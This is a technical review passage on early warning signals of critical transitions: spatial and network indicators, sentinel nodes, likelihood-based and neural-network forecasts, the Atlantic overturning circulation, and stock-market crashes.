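The variance across n identical, independent units estimates V = s²/(2a) with a relative error of about √(2/n). A continuous record of one unit has the same error if it lasts n relaxation times, so a snapshot of 50 units estimates V about as precisely as a record of 50 relaxation times. In practice, the units of a lake district or a meadow are rarely identical and often affect one another.

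### Why neighbours become more alike

The spatial variance is the ordinary variance computed across the units at one moment. It doesn't depend on where each unit lies. Moran's I measures whether neighbours resemble each other:

I = (N/W) · Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of units, x̄ is the average of their values, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the Aᵢⱼ. Four ponds in a row with chlorophyll levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a Moran's I of 0.33. Rearranging the levels to 1, 4, 2 and 3 changes Moran's I to −0.87 but leaves the spatial variance at 1.67.

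To see how slower recovery affects these measures, take a long row of identical units. Each one recovers at rate a, exchanges material with its two neighbours at rate c, and receives its own random shocks:

dxₖ/dt = −a·xₖ + c·(xₖ₋₁ + xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ) + noise

Exchange passes part of each deviation on to the neighbours, while recovery erases it. When recovery is slow, a deviation spreads further before it disappears, so neighbours share more of their history. Solving the equation gives a correlation between neighbours of

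r = (a + 2c − √(a² + 4ac))/(2c)

and a correlation of rᵏ between units k steps apart. In a long row, Moran's I is close to r. With c = 1, a fall in the recovery rate from 2 to 0.2 raises r from 0.27 to 0.64.

The same fall multiplies each unit's variance by only 3.8, compared with ten for isolated units, because exchange evens out local deviations. In a small, tightly linked system, the spatial variance rises even less. The difference between two linked units shrinks at the rate a + 2c, which falls only from 4 to 2.2 in this example. Their common movement slows much more, but a single snapshot can't show this because both measures subtract the units' average.

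### Recovery length in connected yeast

*Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations* (Dai, Korolev and Gore, 2013) tested spatial signals on yeast populations with a known fold bifurcation. The researchers arranged the populations in a row, moved some cells between neighbours, and raised the dilution factor to push them towards collapse. Two fluctuation-based indicators rose before the collapse, but by less than in isolated populations. The researchers suggest that dispersal reduced local variation, as exchange does in the row of identical units.

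They also proposed a new indicator, recovery length, which is the distance over which connected populations recover from a spatial disturbance. If one unit in the row is held permanently below its normal level, its neighbours are depressed too, and by the equation above, the deviation shrinks by the factor r with each step. The distance over which it falls to about 37 per cent is 1/ln(1/r), which is 0.76 steps when a = 2 and 2.25 steps when a = 0.2. When recovery is slow, this distance is close to √(c/a), so it grows with the square root of the relaxation time.

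In the experiment, recovery length increased substantially before the collapse, and Dai and colleagues concluded that it could be a better warning than the fluctuations. An observer can measure recovery length even when the fluctuations are small, because it depends on the average pattern next to a disturbance. But √(c/a) also grows when exchange increases. A manager who sees a longer recovery length after a change in currents or animal movements can't attribute it to lost resilience without also measuring the exchange.

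The disturbance also needs a sharp edge. *A Generalized Spatial Measure for Resilience of Microbial Systems* points out that real disturbances, such as a toxin seeping into soil, often fade gradually across space. The populations may then follow the toxin's gradient, and the width of the pattern would reflect how far the toxin spread rather than how well the populations recover.

### One equation for a whole network

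In a network, any node may affect any other. The nodes can be species, banks that lend to one another, or language-model agents that exchange messages. Near a stable state, the interaction matrix J describes these effects, and its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which a small deviation in node j changes node i. The covariance matrix C contains the variance of each node and the covariance of each pair, and D is the covariance matrix of the random shocks.

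In a short time dt, the interactions change C by (JC + CJᵀ) dt, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and the shocks add D dt. The fluctuations are steady when these changes cancel:

JC + CJᵀ + D = 0

For a single node, J is −a, D is s² and C is V, so the equation reduces to V = s²/(2a).

Two nodes are enough to show where a warning appears. Suppose that node 1 recovers at rate a on its own, node 2 recovers at rate 4, and each affects the other with strength 1. Then J has the rows (−a, 1) and (1, −4). If both receive independent shocks with a variance of 2 per unit of time, the solution is

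Var(x₁) = 4/(4a − 1), Var(x₂) = a/(4a − 1), Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1/(4a − 1)

The system loses stability at a = 0.25.

| a | Slowest recovery rate | Variance of node 1 | Variance of node 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 20.00 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The two nodes start with the same variance. By a = 0.3, it has grown 75-fold in node 1 and less than sixfold in node 2. Close to the threshold, deviations decay most slowly along the dominant eigenvector of J, which has about four units of x₁ for every unit of x₂, so node 1 carries most of the slow fluctuation. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* makes the same point for ecological models near a fold, where only disturbances along the dominant eigenvector return slowly. A node therefore gives no warning if it has no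 component along that eigenvector.

An analyst who can measure every node could use the largest eigenvalue of C, which is the variance in the direction that fluctuates most. In the two-node example, this eigenvalue equals one divided by the slowest recovery rate. This relation holds only when interactions are symmetric and shocks are equal and independent. In the plankton model of Morr and colleagues, the predators fluctuated most even though the prey were closer to collapse.

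Inferring J from C is harder because, for 100 nodes, J can have 10,000 different entries while C has only 5,050. Even with D known and the snapshot covariance C measured perfectly, analysts can't determine J unless they also know, for example, that all interactions are symmetric.

### Choosing which nodes to watch

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases*, looked for a group of molecules that carries most of the signal, which they called a dynamical network biomarker. Near the transition, the molecules in the group should fluctuate more and become more strongly correlated with one another, but less correlated with molecules outside it. Their index combines the three changes:

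index = (average standard deviation in the group × average correlation within the group) / (average correlation with molecules outside)

where the correlations count regardless of sign. The two-node example shows the first two changes. The third occurs because the outside molecules have little part in the slow fluctuation, which makes up a growing share of the group's movement.

The method doesn't require a map of the interactions, but it does require measurements of all the candidate molecules in several samples at each stage of the disease. Chen, Liu and colleagues say a few samples are enough. Using few samples makes the method more practical, but it also makes strong correlations more likely to arise by chance. Among 1,000 unrelated genes measured in ten samples, nearly 200 of the 499,500 pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.9 by chance. A search for a correlated group will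 therefore find one even among unrelated genes, so the group needs to be tested on new samples.

*Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks* reports two such groups of molecules in mice prone to diabetes. The groups marked two critical times, which agreed with earlier reports of when the disease begins in these mice. This agreement supports the timing but doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

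Some networks change in several steps, because some nodes tip earlier than others. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2022), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, simulated this with nodes that each have a low and a high state:

dxᵢ/dt = −(xᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − 4)(xᵢ − 7) + c·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + noise

Without coupling, each node has a low state at 1 and a high state at 7, with a threshold between them at 4. As the coupling strength c rises, each node receives more input from its neighbours. Nodes with many neighbours, or with neighbours already in the high state, tend to tip first. Of 23 networks, including a social network of dolphins, ten clearly tipped in several stages.

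Average autocorrelation usually rose before a group of nodes tipped, and it fell afterwards. A single trend line through the whole record would mix several of these rises and falls, so an analyst has to look for a new trend after each group tips. MacLaren and colleagues computed Kendall's τ separately for each stretch in which no node changed state.

They compared signals from all the nodes with signals from sentinel nodes, a small set chosen for monitoring. The best small set was the five untipped nodes with the largest input from their neighbours. The average standard deviation across these five had a τ of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for all untipped nodes, and both sets did better than the whole network. Five random nodes were of little use. The nodes that had already tipped were also of little use, presumably because higher coupling moved them further from their own threshold.

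Ranking nodes by input requires a map of the links as well as the average state of each neighbour. Picking the five nodes with the largest standard deviation needs no map and worked about as well, but only with a long enough record of every node. Performance declined substantially when MacLaren and colleagues picked these nodes from ten measurements instead of 250. A ranking based on correlations worked fairly well for the dolphin network, with τ between about 0.6 and 0.8, but poorly for a network in which a few nodes had very many links.

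The choice of sentinel nodes also depends on the direction of change. When all nodes started in the high state and coupling fell, the nodes with the smallest input were the best sentinels because they lost their support first. This explains an apparent conflict with Aparicio and others, who found that species with few links made better sentinels in models that began with abundant species and ended in collapse. Their method selects species using only the map of links, but MacLaren and colleagues report that it tended to miss the early stages of a multistage collapse.

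Combining signals from several nodes can reduce random error. If two nodes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging their variance estimates multiplies the sampling error by √((1 + ρ²)/2). The error falls by 29 per cent at ρ = 0 but by only 5 per cent at ρ = 0.9, so the benefit shrinks near a transition, when the most informative nodes move together. Adding a weak node can even make detection harder. In the two-node example, the change from a = 4 to a = 1 is slightly harder to detect with the average of both variances than with node 1 alone.

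Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren built a method on this trade-off in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* (2024). It selects the set of nodes whose combined signal changes most relative to its uncertainty. Applying such a criterion requires the covariances of the nodes under at least two conditions, either measured or calculated from J and D with the equation above.

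### When the nodes differ from the start

A snapshot of different nodes can imitate a warning. Suppose that each node recovers at a fixed rate of 1 and receives a constant input c through each of its k links:

dx/dt = −x + c·k

Each node's stable state is c·k, where c is the coupling strength and k is the node's number of links, so nodes with more links have higher values. Doubling c quadruples the spatial variance, although every node recovers as fast as before and there is no threshold. Differences between nodes can also hide a real warning. If the system depends on the coupling and c falls, the nodes become more alike as they approach collapse, which can offset the rise in spatial variance that would otherwise signal it.

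In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) compare each node with its own past to reduce this problem. They average each node's value xᵢ over the first five snapshots, taken far from the threshold, to get a baseline bᵢ, then compute the variance of either the differences xᵢ − bᵢ or the ratios xᵢ/bᵢ. Neither version requires a map of the links, but both require tracking each node across snapshots and having early data from a safe period.

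They tested the method on 40 networks with four kinds of model: the coupled two-state nodes, species that benefit one another, an epidemic and gene regulation. Varying the coupling or an external stress gave ten scenarios. They counted a success if the signal rose and its rise became significantly steeper before the first node tipped. When coupling fell, the ordinary spatial variance succeeded in at most 20 per cent of the networks in any of the four models. The variance of the differences succeeded in at least 85 per cent of the networks in eight of the ten scenarios, and in 60 per cent in the worst. Moran's I remained unreliable with or without a baseline, so neighbours becoming more alike in a uniform row is a poor guide to what happens in an irregular network.

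The variance of the differences also did better than the variance of a single node over 200 successive measurements. Measuring a random 20 per cent of the nodes gave nearly the same results as measuring all of them.

Part of this success probably comes from the stable states moving rather than from random fluctuations, which were weak in these simulations. In the fold equation, the stable state √m moves by 1/(2√m) per unit change in m, and this quantity is one divided by the recovery rate. Nodes close to their thresholds therefore shift faster than the others, which widens the differences between nodes.

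The baseline removes only the differences that existed at the start. In the linear example, with a baseline taken at coupling c₀, the variance of the differences is (c − c₀)² times the variance of k. This variance rises faster and faster as c increases, so it could pass the test for steepening even though no transition is coming. The ratios would correct for this completely, because every node changes by the same factor, c/c₀. If a common stress added the same amount to nodes with different natural levels, the differences would correct for it but the ratios would not. Bandara and colleagues recommend checking both versions. They controlled false alarms only against a straight line with random noise, so their tests don't show how often a curved but harmless response would set off an alarm.

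### Synchronization seen through a few nodes

Some networks change by falling into step. Clock cells in the brain do this, as do pedestrians on a swaying bridge. A steady state is then the wrong starting point, since each unit keeps moving through its cycle. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, used the Kuramoto model, in which each oscillator has a phase θ and a natural speed ω:

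dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (c/k̄)·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + noise

Here k̄ is the average number of links per node. The sine term speeds up an oscillator when its neighbours are slightly ahead and slows it down when they are slightly behind. With stronger coupling, the oscillators begin to move together.

Kato and Masuda simulated nine networks with 43 to 217 nodes and monitored only three to five nodes in each. They compared the average synchrony of these nodes, the variance of that synchrony over time, and the variance of each node's phase after subtracting its steady rotation. They used a detector that Masuda (2026) describes in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*. It sounds an alarm when a curve that rises without limit at some threshold fits the signal much better than a straight line does. The table gives the percentage of runs with an alarm before the transition.

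| Nodes watched | Average synchrony | Variance of synchrony | Variance of phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen by their behaviour at 90% of the critical coupling | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Chosen by their behaviour at 50% of the critical coupling | 56 | 2 | 88 |
| Nodes with the most links | 76 | 5 | 91 |
| Random nodes | 38 | 2 | 82 |
| Nodes with the fewest links | 9 | 0 | 35 |

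The variance of synchrony works as an early warning signal when it is calculated from all nodes, but not when it is calculated from only a few. Synchrony ranges from 0 to 1, and for n unrelated phases it is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.5 for four. Four oscillators often line up by chance, and the resulting fluctuations in synchrony hide those that warn of a transition. The variance of phases avoids this problem because it is calculated for each node separately.

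Choosing the best nodes requires recording the whole network at one coupling strength, ideally near the threshold, though nobody would know beforehand how near that strength was. Choosing nodes at random requires no such recording, and their phases still gave a warning in 82 per cent of runs, or 94 per cent with twice as many random nodes.

Every simulation ended in synchronization, so Kato and Masuda couldn't measure false alarms. They note that the detector rarely raised an alarm when a signal failed to rise, as with the variance of synchrony in small sets, but this is a mild test. With the best sentinels, the median alarm based on phases came at 63 per cent of the critical coupling, and a network whose coupling rose that far and then stopped might well have triggered the same alarm.

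## Forecasts from fitted models and trained classifiers

A rising indicator suggests that a system is losing stability, but it does not give the probability or date of a transition. A forecast has to give at least one of these, for example a 20 per cent chance that a lake turns turbid within ten years. The extra information comes from assumptions about how systems approach a threshold. An analyst can write these assumptions down as a model and fit it to the observed record, or train a neural network on many simulated approaches to a threshold and use it to classify the record.

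A stated probability also makes a forecast easier to judge. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a transition came and 0 if it didn't. A 20 per cent forecast has a squared error of 0.04 if the lake stays clear and 0.64 if it turns turbid, so a few overconfident forecasts can turn a good average score into a poor one.

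### A stable model against a declining one

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, treated the search for a warning as a choice between two models. In one, the recovery rate a stays constant. In the other, it declines because a control parameter moves steadily towards a fold. Each model predicts every measurement from the one before. If stability is constant and the system was at x, then after an interval Δ the next measurement follows a bell curve with

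mean = θ + (x − θ)·exp(−aΔ)

variance = (s²/(2a))·(1 − exp(−2aΔ))

where θ is the stable state and s the strength of the shocks. The height of the curve at the value actually measured shows how well the model anticipated it. Multiplying these heights over the whole record gives the model's likelihood, L. The analyst chooses the parameters that make each model's likelihood as large as possible and then computes

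δ = 2·(ln L(declining) − ln L(constant))

This uses every measurement, needs no moving window and can handle uneven sampling.

A positive δ alone is weak evidence of declining stability, because the declining model includes constant stability as a special case and so always fits at least as well. To find out how large δ has to be to indicate a decline, Boettiger and Hastings simulated 500 records from each fitted model, fitted both models to all 1,000 records and computed δ for each record. For any threshold, the share of constant-stability records with δ above it is the false-alarm rate, and the share of declining records above it is the detection rate. If the two sets of δ values overlap heavily, no threshold will reliably distinguish declining from constant stability in a record of that kind.

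The same simulations, combined with a base rate, give the probability that a record is declining. If the base rate is 5 per cent and the observed δ is four times as common among the declining records as among the constant ones, that probability is 17 per cent.

Boettiger and Hastings applied the method to 40 measurements of a simulated population, 16 of a laboratory population of water fleas, and 121 from an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. They compared δ with Kendall's τ for the variance in a moving window.

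| Record | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: δ | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The variance trend did little better than chance on both real records, even though the simulations met the theory's assumptions. δ did much better, except on the simulated population when the analyst wanted to detect 90 per cent of the collapses.

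The perfect score for the ice core means that records simulated from the two fitted models are easy to tell apart. It doesn't show that the Antarctic climate was approaching a fold. If the recovery rate had stayed constant while the shocks grew stronger, neither model would be right, but the one with a declining recovery rate would probably fit better because it allows the variance to rise. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the method doesn't apply to systems that violate the assumptions both models share, though a poor fit by both can reveal such a violation.

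### How a trend becomes a date

An analyst can forecast the date of a transition by extending the decline in the recovery rate to zero, but the date depends on the type of bifurcation. Suppose that a system's recovery rate is 1 per year in the first part of a record and 0.8 per year a century later. For a fold, the analyst should extend the square of the rate in a straight line, which puts the threshold 278 years after the first estimate. For a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, the analyst should extend the rate itself, which puts the threshold 500 years after the first estimate.

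Measurement error makes the forecast even less reliable. If the second estimate comes from 50 years of continuous recording, its relative error is about √(2/(0.8 × 50)), or 22 per cent. An estimate 22 per cent too low would put the fold at year 164, and one 22 per cent too high would put it beyond year 2,000. An estimate 25 per cent too high would erase the trend and leave no date. The data may therefore rule out a very early transition but hardly limit how late it could be.

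Masuda measured such errors for his variance-based detector, which fits the curve

V = A·(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B

to the variance V at successive values of a control parameter u. The fitted u_c is the forecast threshold. In theory γ is 1/2 at a fold and 1 at a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, but the method estimates it from the data. The curve has to beat a straight line clearly at three successive values of u to trigger an alarm.

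Across seven simulated tests, the detector gave an alarm before the bifurcation in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Locating the threshold was much harder. In a system with two stable states and a fold at 3.08, the forecasts averaged 3.01 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the earliest alarms put the threshold far too low. When the noise was correlated over time and the steps in u were uneven and unknown, the detector still gave early alarms in 99 per cent of runs, but the standard deviation of the forecasts rose to 3.9, more than the distance from the starting point to the fold.

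Masuda also ran 200 simulations without a bifurcation. In half of them the variance grew linearly, and in the other half a population responded smoothly to harvesting. None triggered an alarm, although Kendall's τ averaged 0.87 in the first group, higher than in any of the systems that did reach a bifurcation. The method clearly improves on τ here, but a linear rise is the easiest case for a method that compares a curve with a straight line. If the shock strength s grew linearly instead, the variance would grow as s², and the curve might well fit it better than the line. Masuda did not test the method on real data because experimental evidence that the variance rises sharply near a threshold is still limited.

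### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known forecast of this kind concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. Continuous measurements of its strength began only in 2004, according to the World Climate Research Programme, so researchers who want a longer record have to use a fingerprint, a quantity that should vary with the circulation. One example is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, the rotating currents south of Greenland, because a weaker circulation carries less heat there. In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021), Niklas Boers reported warning signals in several fingerprints based on temperature and salinity.

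*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates when the collapse would come by fitting a fold model to about 150 years of the subpolar gyre fingerprint. The central assumption, given in their conference abstract *Timing the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), is that a control parameter moves linearly over time towards its critical value. The published paper puts the collapse around mid-century if emissions continue on their current course, and the preprint gives 2057. A press report quoted in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives a range of 2025 to 2095. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, considers a full collapse this century unlikely, as the WCRP points out.

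The 70-year range covers the uncertainty in fitting the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examined whether the record was long enough for a warning, which depends on how fast the threshold approaches, how long a window it takes to detect a change, and how soon noise alone might cause a jump. In their preprint, they describe the conditions as "marginally fulfilled".

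Ben-Yami and others objected in 2024 that even if a tipping point is approaching, the uncertainties are too large to predict its date from historical data. They questioned the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of single records to represent the whole circulation, and the quality of the early data.

The assumptions are the hardest of these to defend. The fold model requires the circulation to stay close to its moving stable state, but Clarke and colleagues estimate that the circulation responds about as slowly as the climate is now changing, or more slowly. Du Plessis and colleagues add that another part of the system may become the slowest to recover, which would abruptly change the trend, or that a smaller transition may come before the large one. As evidence that a smaller transition is possible in the Atlantic, they cite a simple model in which random variations in fresh water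 have a 15 per cent chance of causing a partial collapse within 100 years.

The fingerprint may also change for reasons unrelated to the circulation, such as winds or air pollution that cools the sea surface. Changes in measurement coverage can also produce a false warning. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, and sparse early measurements add random error with a variance of 1. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.3. If better coverage later cuts the error variance to 0.25, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.48 although the ocean hasn't changed. The measured variance would fall in this case, but filling gaps in the early data by interpolation can distort both indicators.

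Using more than one fingerprint partly addresses this problem. *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, a 2024 follow-up to the forecast, proposes a statistical method for extracting the signal that several fingerprints have in common. The method reduces errors that affect only one fingerprint, but it can't remove shared biases, which are likely among fingerprints based on the same historical ship measurements.

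Another approach replaces generic indicators with one specific to this circulation, the fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) uses this indicator to argue that the circulation is heading towards a collapse, and *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (September 2026) challenges the claim that the circulation has weakened. Even if it hasn't, it could still be losing stability, since its average strength can stay steady while recovery slows. But the paper also raises doubts about what the fingerprints measure, and the forecast depends on their fluctuations.

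The dispute is therefore still open in 2026. The predicted date deserves much less confidence than the general concern that the circulation could collapse. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) analysed ten climate-model runs that all followed the same middle-of-the-road emissions scenario. The circulation stayed fairly strong in eight runs and became much weaker in two. If the real ocean behaves like this model, even a perfect forecast would give a probability rather than a year.

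### Networks trained on simulated transitions

*Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury and others, 2021) trained a neural network on many simulated records instead of fitting one model to one record. The researchers generated random systems of equations, simulated them with noise as they approached a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, and added records without a bifurcation. The network learned to tell these cases apart and returns a probability for each when given a new record. It can use patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, and users don't have to decide beforehand which bifurcation is coming.

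But the network's probabilities depend on its training set. If half of the simulated records approach a bifurcation, the network learns a base rate of 50 per cent, which is far too high for most lakes. Du Plessis and colleagues note that such classifiers remain prone to false alarms, especially on systems unlike the training data. They also note that it is unclear what a 100 per cent probability of tipping means if the forcing could still change.

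Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, tried to make a classifier adapt to new systems. Their network, TipPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. They trained it on about a million tasks built from some 120,000 random systems. Each system had a core with a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, and this core drove a network of other variables. TipPFN learned to estimate what fraction of the distance to the bifurcation remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the threshold. In use, it can receive up to three earlier records from the same system, marked with their distance from a transition, and it compares the new record with them without retraining. This is called in-context learning.

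The table shows some of the AUC values, averaged over different lead times. Some records without a transition moved towards the threshold but stopped short of it.

| Test | Variance trend | Bury's network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Harvested population, fold | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Atlantic box model, slow forcing | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
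| Atlantic box model, fast forcing | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Water flea extinctions | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory Hopf transition | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Most of TipPFN's advantage comes from the examples. Without them, its average was only 0.07 above that of Bury's network, and it did no better than chance on two of the three real datasets. The comparison also favours TipPFN because it could take several variables as input, while the older methods took one. Bury's network needs at least 500 measurements, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad the shorter records.

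Examples can also mislead. For seizures, a single example lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.36, and two examples raised it to 0.82. A patient with epilepsy may have had many recorded seizures, but there is no record of today's Atlantic circulation collapsing before, so examples for a system like this have to come from a simulation. Simulated examples worked well for the water fleas, whose extinction a simple population model can reproduce, but an error in an ocean model's threshold would carry over to the classifier.

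Sevinchan and colleagues also applied TipPFN to six real records without giving it examples. It indicated instability two minutes before a power failure became apparent and estimated when a laboratory population of cyanobacteria would collapse to within about a week. These cases are encouraging, but they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

CT-eProber, a system published in January 2026, is built on T5, a language model with about three billion parameters. Its developers adapted T5 to take measurements as input instead of text by training added parameters equal to about 0.2 per cent of the model's size. Unlike Bury's network and TipPFN, CT-eProber is trained on real, labelled transitions from the field where it will be used. Its predictions of when batteries would begin to lose capacity rapidly had an average error below 7 per cent. For banking crises in 18 countries between 1870 and 2016,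 its AUC was 0.87 one year ahead, 0.96 two years ahead and 0.83 five years ahead.

Its accuracy on the crisis data, 97 to 99 per cent, is little or no better than that of a system that never raised an alarm. Such a system would be right 97 per cent of the time, because the data contain 88 crises and 2,630 normal cases. The developers also split the data at random into training and test sets. Each case covers ten years, and neighbouring cases from one country share nine of them, so some test cases may be nearly the same as training cases. A test on later decades or on unseen countries would be harder and much closer to real forecasting.

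### When a wrong model is worse than none

Bury's network performed excellently on the Atlantic box model when the forcing was slow, but far worse than chance when it was fast, with an AUC of 0.10. The network had been trained to recognize approaching bifurcations, whereas the circulation in the fast runs collapsed because conditions changed too quickly. Reversing the network's output would have given an AUC of 0.90, but only someone who already knew why the circulation collapsed would have known to reverse it.

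Nathaniel and colleagues looked for an indicator that covers both cases, using a method named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. The method describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule for a larger set of quantities. In the fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², the change in x depends on x². The change in x² is 2mx − 2x³, which depends on x³, and so on without end. Any finite set therefore leaves an error, called the Koopman residual. In theory, this residual grows as a system slows down near a bifurcation. If the set also includes the forcing, the residual can grow when the system falls behind its moving stable state.

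In simulations of rate-induced transitions, variance and autocorrelation rose whether or not a transition occurred, but the residual that included the forcing rose much more in runs with a transition. The method needs a record of the forcing, and Nathaniel and colleagues acknowledge that other poorly captured dynamics can also raise the residual. Their test on the ten climate-model runs is too small to be conclusive, because with two runs that collapsed and eight that didn't, the AUC of an indicator with no predictive skill has a standard deviation of about 0.24.

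A model's assumed structure helps most when independent evidence supports it, such as an experiment that has located the fold or direct measurements of how a population of AI agents responds. It also helps when the record is too short for a moving window, as with the 16 measurements of water fleas. Without such evidence, the analyst can fit several rival models, including one with changing noise and no threshold, and check whether the forecast changes. If a fold and a transcritical bifurcation fit equally well but give dates two centuries apart, the forecast has to include both. The same check is needed for market crash models that also predict a date, based on oscillations that speed up as the crash nears.

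## The record before financial crashes

A stock-market crash looks like a critical transition. Prices fall a long way within days and may take years to recover, and losses can force investors to sell, which lowers prices further. But slowing down would precede a crash only if prices had a stable level to which they returned after small disturbances, and some slowly changing condition weakened that return. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, neither is true, because prices already reflect what investors know. If so, only unexpected news moves prices, and no indicator computed from past prices can predict a crash.

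### Rising variability without slowing down

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, tested for critical slowing down in three American stock indices, a German one and a British one. They studied the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, though only the Dow Jones record covered all four. For each crash they took the 1,000 trading days before the index peaked, removed the trend and computed the indicators in a 500-day moving window. Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Variance and the power of low-frequency fluctuations rose strongly before every crash on the Dow. Power at high frequencies rose about as much, so there was no reddening, which is a shift in relative power toward low frequencies.

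To explain this, Guttal and colleagues simulated a system with two stable states in which only the shocks grew stronger. Power rose at all frequencies while autocorrelation stayed level, until a shock pushed the system into its lower state. The markets showed the same pattern, so they concluded that crashes are probably noise-induced transitions. But the evidence is equally consistent with markets that have no second stable state and merely became more volatile.

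They then searched 115 years of the Dow for periods in which Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9 for both variance and low-frequency power. They found 16 such alarms, of which nine preceded a crisis and seven were false. Every known crash had an alarm before it. But the alarm before the dot-com crash of March 2000 began in December 1995, and an investor who sold then would have missed more than four years of rising prices.

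A one-year horizon gives a fairer picture. By the dates they list, seven of the 16 alarms began within a year before one of their eight crises. Those eight years make up 7 per cent of the record, so about one alarm would be expected to do so by chance. However, they matched each alarm with the nearest recorded crisis, and the four lesser crises, including one in Israel in 1983, may well be on the list only because an alarm was close by. For the four major crashes alone, three alarms began within a year before a crash. That is still more than the 0.6 expected by chance, though the comparison rests on only three events.

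### Why autocorrelation says little about prices

Let p be the logarithm of a price and r the daily return, so that each day

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + rₜ

If returns are unpredictable, their autocorrelation is about zero in both calm and turbulent times. The price retains the full effect of every past return, so its recovery rate is zero and its autocorrelation is close to 1 long before any crash. Autocorrelation, the warning indicator, therefore has little room to rise in either series.

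Removing the trend seems to solve the problem, because the residuals do return to the smooth curve. But this return is partly an artefact. For a pure random walk, subtracting a bell-weighted average with a bandwidth of 10 days leaves residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.80, and a bandwidth of 40 days gives about 0.95. The variance of the residuals is roughly

V = 0.23 · w · s²

where w is the bandwidth in days and s² is the variance of daily returns. In such a market the analyst's smoothing sets the autocorrelation, while the variance follows the volatility of returns. Guttal and colleagues' result is about what one would expect from a random walk whose steps grow larger.

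Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used log prices for this reason, with a bandwidth of 10 days. They examined Black Monday in October 1987, the 1997 Asian crisis, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. For 2008 they added the TED spread, an interest-rate gap that reflects fear of bank failures, and the VIX, a measure of expected volatility. The table gives Kendall's tau for two lengths of record before each crisis, with a moving window half as long as the record.

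| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, S&P 500 | 0.78 | −0.57 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Asian crisis, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Dot-com crash, NASDAQ | −0.67 | −0.56 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2008, TED spread | 0.49 | −0.38 | −0.86 | 0.33 |
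| 2008, VIX | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.74 | −0.39 |

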